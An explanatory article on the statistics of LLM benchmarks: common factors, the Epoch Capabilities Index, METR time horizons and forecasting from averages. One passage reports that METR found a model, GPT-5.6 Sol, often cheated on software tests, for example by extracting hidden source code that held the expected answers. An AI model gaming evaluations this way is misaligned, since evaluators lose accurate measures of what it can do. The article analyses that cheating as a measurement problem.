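To measure how far one number per model can replace the table, researchers first standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark where models average 90 counts the same as one where they average 20. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and its weights are proportional to the benchmarks' loadings. The component's variance divided by the number of columns is the share of the table's variance that it explains.

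If all pairs of K benchmarks have the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

With five benchmarks, a correlation of 0.875 gives a share of 90%, and no correlation at all still gives 20%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75% with two benchmarks but only 55% with ten, so shares from tables with different numbers of benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, first sets aside variance specific to one benchmark, such as noise or the effect of an odd answer format.

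Nineteen of Krakauer's models had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance. Its weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, and five equal weights would each be 0.447, so the component is practically the plain mean of the standardised scores. Two larger samples gave lower figures. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, with loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. In human test batteries, the first component typically explains 40 to 60%.

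These are strong common factors, but they leave more room for differences between similar models than the percentages suggest. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the common factor explains 75% of the variance, the gap between two models with identical factor scores will still have a standard deviation of 14 points. At 90% the figure is 9 points, and at 66% it is 16. Part of this gap is measurement noise. Such differences hardly matter when someone compares a model from 2020 with one from 2025, but they matter a lot to a buyer choosing between two current models with nearly equal averages. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with quite different strengths but ratings of 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

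### One factor or eight?

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, giving them names such as "Domain QA" and "Social & ethical judgment". Their tasks included summaries, dialogues and legal documents and were more varied than those in most batteries, which may partly explain the contrast with the single-factor results.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above one, meaning they explained more variance than a single standardised benchmark does, and aimed to cover 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The eigenvalue rule tends to keep too many factors when there are few models. In one of Krakauer's tables, with nine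 models and six benchmarks, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 1.49, so the eigenvalue rule would have kept it. Parallel analysis discarded it because 1.49 was below 1.92, the value that the second eigenvalue exceeded in 5% of shuffled tables.

After choosing the number of factors, an analyst can still rotate them, which changes how the variance is divided among them but not how well they reproduce the table. Suppose four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, and loadings of 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 on a second factor. The general factor explains 64% of the variance and the second explains 16%. After a 45-degree rotation, the loadings are 0.85, 0.85, 0.28 and 0.28 on one factor and 0.28, 0.28, 0.85 and 0.85 on the other. Each factor now explains 40%, and the general factor seems to have disappeared, but both sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Analysts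 like such rotations because they make the factors easier to name. A table can therefore yield a list of several "skills" and still have a strong common factor, and the size of the largest rotated factor is poor evidence of whether it does.

A common factor is also general only across the benchmarks in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their results on the visual pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. The second correlation is very uncertain with only ten models, but it's a reason not to assume that the factor extends to whatever a new test measures.

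Some tests even load negatively on the common factor. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ranked 15 models by several methods of measuring persuasion. The correlation between a method's ranking and general capability ranged from 0.90, for arguing about matters of opinion, to −0.57, for a task built on false claims. More capable models declined that task more often, which lowered their rank. An average over such tests would mix persuasive skill with willingness to comply.

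### Did the common factor weaken?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks (the five above without GPQA Diamond).

| Released | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, building ever larger models, and then began to specialise. The last group includes early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many steps before answering.

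The 64% can't support this explanation. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 63% of the variance on average, because some weighted sum of the scores always fits well when there are so few models. Even with seven models, the first component reached 64% in one case out of twenty when Krakauer shuffled the scores. Krakauer accepts that the result for the last group is only descriptive.

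The fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing a group of eight models with a group of seven. The average correlation in the group of seven was 0.73, and a single correlation of that size, measured on seven models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Noise could also explain the fall without any specialisation. As strong models approach full marks on benchmarks such as GSM8K, more of the remaining difference between them is noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with complete scores, the first component explained 93% of the variance.

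After removing the first component from the five-benchmark table, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the residuals were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as a set of trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. But the first component is almost an equal-weight mean, so each model's five residuals must add up to roughly zero. If the residuals vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate.

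### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most score tables have many gaps, because people rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on very easy ones. Averaging the available scores would therefore compare models on different mixes of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead fits a common factor to the incomplete table to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The model behind it resembles the two-parameter model from test theory, but with whole benchmarks as the items. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b (its discrimination). The expected score is

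σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The fit chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the recorded ones.

Suppose model X took only an easy benchmark, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and scored 88%. Model Y took only a hard one, with difficulty 3 and slope 2, and scored 50%. Their capabilities are 2 and 3, so Y is ahead although its only score is 38 points lower. The fit also predicts the missing scores, 12% for X on the hard benchmark and 95% for Y on the easy one. The benchmarks' difficulties can be compared because other models have taken both. Epoch uses the index to compare models that never took the same tests, and to track progress over periods in which scores on older benchmarks have approached the maximum.

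A single capability value per model can't show that models are good at different things. In 2025, Epoch looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores and found one with Anthropic's Claude models at one end, which it called "Claudiness". Models at that end do relatively well on tasks that require a long series of actions and relatively badly on vision and mathematics. So the index can give two models the same value even though one is better for automating office work and the other for reading diagrams.

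Another objection is that a point on the index has no fixed meaning. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, adapts the method but puts Kimi K2.7 at 0 and counts ten points for every unit of log-odds.

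The capability scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but this is harmless, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. A harder problem is that the same gain in capability changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. One unit multiplies the odds by 1.6 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. We therefore can't translate a ten-point gain into tasks completed without naming the benchmark. The logistic curve is also an assumption, and another S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

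None of this changes the order of the models much. In *FrontierCS 2*, the index and the plain pass rate rank the agents in almost the same order. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale to adjust AI prices for quality. Across 504 models, that scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index. The paper also warns that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". This seems right, because the paper's scale has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. If Epoch's index follows release dates equally closely, shared timing alone would make the two scales correlate at about 0.77.

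The same paper leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several, because too much of its table is missing to analyse the variation that remains after the common factor. A good fit to an incomplete table is therefore weaker evidence for one dimension than a good fit to a complete table.

### What inflates the correlations

Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone produces positive correlations between benchmark scores. In Krakauer's data, a linear trend in release date accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Two benchmarks with nothing in common except those trends would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

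Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend line from each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below what its date predicted. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. The first component fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still kept one factor and no more. So a model that was good for its time on one benchmark was usually good for its time on the others. (If progress was faster in some years than in others, a straight line leaves some of the shared trend in the data, so 77% may still be too high.)

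The relevant figure depends on the question. Someone asking whether average scores separated the models of 2025 from those of 2023 should use 90%, because the passage of time is part of that question. Someone choosing among this month's releases should use the lower figure, or an even lower one if the candidates are all near the top.

Removing the trend doesn't deal with the other sources of inflation that Krakauer lists. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so models may do well on several benchmarks because the same sources helped with all of them. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. A company that puts more effort into this will do better on all of them, so the table will show a common factor that partly measures that effort. The cause of the correlation doesn't matter for describing results on those benchmarks, but it matters for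 predicting performance on a task that no developer had in mind, because an advantage from targeted effort would shrink or vanish there.

### Is the common factor just model size?

Larger models also tend to be better at everything, so the common factor might measure little more than size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this using 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

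The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Pairs ranged from 0.93, for two tasks about looking up attributes in lists, to 0.11, for judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask, predicting scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters. The residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, had an average correlation of 0.48. So size accounts for some of the agreement between subtasks, but models that do unusually well for their size on one subtask still tend to do so on the others.

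To separate size from ability more formally, Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model. An ordinary factor model has two layers, with hidden capabilities producing the scores, plus an error for each benchmark. Kearns adds a layer above them, in which the logarithm of model size influences the capabilities. The scores also go through a transformation that turns the S-shaped relation between capability and score into a straight line and allows for lucky guesses. (On a question with two options, a model that knows nothing still scores 50%.)

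In the ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. In the new model this factor split into several smaller ones, and Kearns concludes that it was an illusory proxy for scale. But Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without size, and the result undermines that conclusion.

| Version of the model | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Untransformed scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
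| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding model size changes almost nothing. The factor split when Kearns transformed the scores, but a general factor can spread over several others without getting weaker, as the rotation example showed. The three factors in the last row all rise with model size, so they probably still have a good deal in common.

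Two other results from the same data support this. The largest eigenvalue, which doesn't depend on rotation, fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of a possible 19 (62% to 49%) when Kearns controlled for model size. Kearns also left out each subtask in turn and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size as the only predictor, 1.47 with principal components of the other subtasks, and 1.16 with the structured model. The difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.64), but both errors are less than half the error from size alone. Other benchmark scores seem to provide a lot of information about a model that its number of parameters doesn't.

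But parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in how much text their developers trained them on. Kearns doesn't control for this difference, so it may explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 4,395 models share only 64 architectures.

### A factor can summarise without causing

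A strong first component shows that scores are correlated, but not that a single general ability in the models produces them. Godfrey Thomson pointed this out to Spearman in 1916. If every test draws on a random 87.5% of a large pool of small, independent skills, any two tests share many skills and correlate at 0.875. The first component of five such tests would account for 90% of the variance, the same as in Krakauer's table, even though no general ability exists. Theories in which skills help one another develop also predict positive correlations without a general cause.

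Thomson's possibility matters most when developers use the average to guide changes to a model. A developer who improves one or two skills may leave the rest of the pool unchanged, in which case the average rises without the general improvement that usually accompanies a higher average.

Two skills can also be correlated across models even when training a model in one makes it worse at the other. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but most typists make more mistakes when they speed up. Similarly, models that are better at mathematics may generally be better at conversation because well-funded developers build models that are good at both, even if further training in mathematics makes a given model worse at conversation. Kearns therefore makes no causal claim, and suggests intervening on the parts of a network linked to a capability to learn more.

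### The same order, different verdicts

Indices of general capability agree closely on the order of models, but they may not be interchangeable. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test, because it reports the same analysis with several indices.

Spangher and colleagues wanted to know which concepts language models can explain to one another, and whether stronger models will be able to explain the rest. One model labels texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model is shown the labels and writes a rule to explain them. The first model then applies this rule to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the new labels match those from the original concept. They did this for 1,270 concepts with 14 open models and plotted the results for each concept against a capability index. The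 curve was still rising for 884 concepts, had reached a threshold for 321, and levelled off below the threshold for the remaining 65, which they call "bounded".

Their index is the models' overall performance on 240 simple judgements that a computer program can check. They also tried using the first principal component of five sub-scores from the same judgements as the index. The two indices ranked the 14 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, but switching to the second changed 30% of the verdicts and reduced the number of bounded concepts from 65 to 12.

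The difference came from the spacing of the strongest models. The top four spanned 0.42 units on the original index but only 0.13 on the alternative. Suppose four models score 40, 60, 70 and 72 on some task. If their capabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores seem to be leveling off. If their capabilities are 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.6, the scores rise in a straight line, at 20 points per unit, with no sign of a limit. When Spangher and colleagues used equally spaced ranks, which put more distance between the top models, the number of bounded concepts rose to 273.

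Measurement error in the index changed the results much less. Redrawing each model's value within its margin of error 100 times gave between 46 and 100 bounded concepts, and the most common verdict matched the original for 97% of all concepts. The common factor was also strong. Across the 950 concepts for which all 14 models had results, the first component explained 80% of the variance and correlated at 0.95 with the original index. A table can be very close to one-dimensional without determining how far apart the models are along that dimension.

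Testing a stronger model gives evidence about a supposed limit without relying on how far apart the index places the weaker models. Spangher and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which scored far above the other models on their index, and all 65 bounded concepts stayed below the threshold. This result supports the original verdicts better than the shape of the curves does, though one model can't show that later ones will fail too. Forecasts that extend a capability index also rely on its spacing, because whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down depends on how many points separate one year's best model from the next.

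## Trends: when an average forecasts better than its parts

Measuring progress in human working time avoids the arbitrary units of a capability index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has models attempt the same tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

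In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. That trend averages over many software and research tasks, and it wasn't clear whether other kinds of work would follow it.

### Different levels, similar trends

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applies the method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. On visual computer use, where a model operates software through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

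A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use is about two years behind software. Someone who knows this delay can forecast computer use from the software trend. In the working model, the two domains have very different constants a_g but similar loadings if we put horizons on a logarithmic scale.

Tesla's self-driving software doesn't fit this pattern. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and found that the driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. If these rates continued for five years, software horizons would double 15 times and driving horizons three times, for an average of nine doublings. A forecast of nine doublings could be right for the average and still be off by a factor of 64 for each domain, too low for software and too high for driving.

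METR had very little data on domains where models have short time horizons, so it couldn't say whether those domains usually catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that people build benchmarks for the abilities that models are about to acquire, which would make progress look faster and more uniform than it is.

In a January 2026 note on METR's website, one of the original study's main authors wrote that horizons still differ between domains by orders of magnitude. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while METR's estimate for the related Claude Opus 4.5 on software was then nearly five hours. METR expects a spread of several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

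### When a time horizon means something

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β·(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where σ is again the logistic curve, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β). On METR's own suite β averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have a β below 0.25, METR considers the horizon too poorly defined to use.

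The reason for such a threshold becomes clear when we compare slopes.

| Slope β | Odds of failure when length doubles | Increase in length that lowers success from 80% to 20% | Effect on the horizon of scoring 55% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | × 1.8 | 25-fold | × 1.3 |
| 0.25 | × 1.3 | 2,200-fold | × 1.7 |
| 0.15 | × 1.2 | 370,000-fold | × 2.5 |

When the slope is shallow, a few lucky answers can double the horizon.

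Video length fails the test because accuracy falls only slowly as videos get longer. On Video-MME, a video question-answering benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taking one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths gives a slope of only about 0.15. METR calculates that the model would still be right more than half of the time on 1,000-minute videos, but that length is not very informative about how much work the model can do.

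METR checked whether irrelevant footage was the cause by running GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose creators marked the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the success rate by only 0.9 points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR attributes this to questions about long videos not needing more steps than questions about short ones. A person with a video player can also skip to the relevant part.

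Pay fails too, and this is harder to explain. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and one would expect a job that pays more to take longer and be harder. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with price. METR recommends reporting the plain average for this benchmark, or the share of the money earned, instead of a "task value horizon". (The author of the January 2026 note still didn't know why price and difficulty were unrelated.)

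The computer-use result depends on an untested slope. METR had no task-by-task results for the two computer-use benchmarks, so it assumed that β was 0.6 there as well. Suppose for simplicity that all the tasks on a benchmark have the same length t and that a model's score is s. The formula then gives

log₂ h = log₂ t + (1/β)·log(s/(1−s))

so the growth rate of the horizon is inversely proportional to the slope. If the true slope for computer use is 0.3, the horizon doubles twice as fast as METR's estimate. If it's 1.2, the horizon takes twice as long to double. METR saw an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose true slope is well above 0.6, where the assumed value exaggerated the growth. The finding that software and computer use improve at similar rates is therefore less secure than the finding that they are far apart in level.

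### The task mix and the scoring rule

METR changed the mix of tasks in its suite in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR had also moved to new testing software, and the two trends covered slightly different sets of models, but it attributes most of the change in the estimates to the tasks and to random noise.

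Even a steady trend describes one particular mix of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks in METR's data lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. With so few tasks, a company could considerably raise its horizon, even unintentionally, by training on a handful of topics.

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few optimisation tasks on which the model did especially well.

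METR also found that better performance on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon. In contrast, raising any one part of a mean with positive weights always raises the mean.

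The scoring rule mattered much more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
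| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Discarding the attempts isn't a neutral compromise, because it changes the mix of tasks: it left METR with no data for several informative long ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

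METR has since widened the range of tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. A larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

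OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows similar gaps in the company's own data. It estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The gap between the two hardly changed, so the trend in either would have predicted the other well. But success also varied by kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A manager who wants to hand one of these jobs to an agent needs the success rate for that job.

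In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend, including those that extend it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Five months of one company's estimates can't establish a long-run rate. Still, benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so there's little reason to expect the same trend for a mix of work that is mostly messy.

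### Forecasting an average and forecasting a task

Several studies have directly compared forecasts of average scores with forecasts of scores on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen (2024) fitted curves relating scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and extended them over a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard were off by an average of 6 points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection.

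An average over many tasks is easier to forecast partly because errors cancel. If each of G tasks has a forecast error with standard deviation σ_e, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

σ_e · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/G)

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks. With independent errors, 18 points would shrink to 3.8, and a correlation of only 0.07 is enough to raise that to 6. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks couldn't bring the error below 4.8 points. (This is a rough calculation, because Owen's single tasks weren't all from BIG-Bench Hard.)

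Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, used them to predict a larger model's loss (its error at guessing the next piece of text), and then converted that loss into an average error rate over 17 tasks. Experiments with a twentieth of the compute predicted this average well for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but individual tasks were much harder to predict. They had chosen tasks on which even small models clearly beat random guessing, so their result provides little evidence about tasks on which small models do no better than chance.

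A better forecast of the average helps someone who cares about one subtask only if the average also improves the forecast for that subtask. It can do so when subtasks have different levels but share a trend. Suppose a subtask has five past scores at regular intervals, each with a measurement error of 5 points, and someone extends its straight-line trend two intervals ahead. The forecast has a standard error of 6.7 points, mostly because five noisy scores give an imprecise estimate of the slope. If 25 such subtasks have the same slope, the forecaster can estimate the slope from all of them and use the subtask's own scores only to estimate its level. The standard error then falls to 2.6 points.

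In this example, forecasting a subtask with the average slope gives a smaller expected error than using its own history, as long as the subtask's true slope is within about 1.5 points per interval of the average. With longer records or less noise, the permitted difference shrinks, and eventually the subtask's own history gives the better forecast.

METR's check of its modelling assumptions is a real example of borrowing across models. METR removed one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the success curve to the remaining tasks and predicted how each model would do on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best of all the methods METR tried, because estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

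With a shared slope, METR's formula is the Rasch model with the logarithm of task length as the item difficulty. The weighted share of tasks that a model completes is then a sufficient statistic for its horizon. This supports the suspicion in *How to game the METR plot* that the horizon may add little information beyond plain accuracy. The horizon is still more convenient for forecasting, because it can keep doubling after scores on the older, shorter tasks have reached 100%.

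### Forecasts that guide training decisions

Developers usually need to know which of two options will turn out better, and rarely need an exact future score, but they can afford to try both only on a small scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 25 different collections of text and measured how often the better of two collections for small models was also better for models with a billion parameters.

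Ranking the collections by the average benchmark score of models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods that fitted a trend over several model sizes made better decisions for the same compute. A forecast can therefore get the order right without accurately modeling how scores grow with model size, as long as the collections' relative positions are stable.

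MMLU and ARC, both sets of exam questions, allowed good decisions with much less compute than HellaSwag did, and several other benchmarks remained unreliable. So an equal-weight average isn't necessarily the best predictor, since it includes benchmarks that add mostly noise at small scale. Magnusson and colleagues also got better predictions by replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability a model gives to the right answer. In a small model, that probability may rise for a long time before the right answer becomes the model's first choice, and accuracy doesn't measure this progress.

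Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of forecasting to reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the mean success rate on a fixed set of held-out mathematics problems and fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the success rate at the start and A the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), the mean is 0.40 at C_mid, 0.50 after 30,000 GPU-hours and 0.56 after 90,000.

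Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the earlier part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run of their ScaleRL recipe, and the later results stayed close to it. They also found that details such as how to normalise the advantages mainly change how quickly a run approaches its ceiling and barely affect the ceiling itself. This fits Davis and Recht's doubts about whether the choice of h matters much in the end, at least for the mean.

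The smooth ScaleRL curve could come from sudden jumps on individual problems just as well as from gradual improvement on each one. Suppose that, for each problem it learns, the model goes from always failing to always succeeding when training compute reaches a threshold C_i, which differs between problems. The mean success rate at compute C then depends on the share of these problems whose C_i is below C. If the C_i follow a log-logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, this share is exactly 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), as in the ScaleRL curve. Telling sudden jumps from gradual improvement requires looking at the problems separately.

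### A power law that no single problem follows

Repeated attempts are a clearer case, because we can derive what happens to each problem. A 50% success rate at some task length can average over tasks with very different success rates. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. More attempts will therefore help on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

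Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Now take a benchmark where p is 0.5 for 90% of the problems and 0.001 for the other 10%. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = 0.9 × 0.5^k + 0.1 × 0.999^k

| Attempts | Failure, problem with p = 0.5 | Failure, problem with p = 0.001 | Average failure |
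|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 90.5% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The average success rate on one attempt is 45%. If every problem had that success rate, only 0.25% of problems would remain unsolved after ten attempts, but the actual share is 10%. The easy problems stop contributing to the failure rate almost immediately, and after that it depends entirely on the hard ones.

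This mixture's failure rate drops quickly, stays almost flat, and then falls exponentially once k reaches the thousands, because no problems are harder than p = 0.001. This isn't a power law, in which each doubling of k would multiply the failure rate by the same factor. A power law requires that some harder problems always remain. If the benchmark also had problems at p = 0.0001, p = 0.00001 and so on, with each group smaller than the last by a constant factor, then every tenfold increase in attempts would solve roughly one more group.

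Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, state the general condition. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities over the problems, and suppose that near zero it behaves like c·p^(b−1), for positive constants b and c. The average failure rate is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · f(p) dp

When k is large, only problems with very small p still contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

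F(k) ≈ c · k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1)·exp(−u) du = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the value of the integral from zero to infinity, doesn't depend on k. The average therefore follows a power law with exponent b. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about a tenth. If b = 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so an average that follows a power law implies this kind of density near zero.

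They tested the argument on the Pythia family of language models and 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using data from earlier work that had found the power law without explaining it. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over problems followed a power law. (Both studies actually measure the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.) The success probabilities also had the tail of very small values that the argument requires.

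The power law is a good way to forecast how many of the benchmark's problems the model will solve with ten times as many attempts, although it is wrong for every individual problem. Using the individual problems' success rates can improve this forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the exponent b. The standard way fits a line to the average curve on logarithmic axes. Their alternative fits a distribution to the problems' single-attempt success rates and calculates the curve from it. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, the alternative had about a tenth of the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy.

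The alternative has to assume a shape for the unobservable part of the distribution. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at each problem, it will usually record no successes on a problem it has a 0.0001 chance of solving per attempt, just as it would on a problem it can never solve. Schaeffer and colleagues use the number of problems with no successes, but they have to extrapolate how the success probabilities of those problems are distributed. If some are truly impossible, the average failure rate will eventually stop falling, regardless of the fitted exponent.

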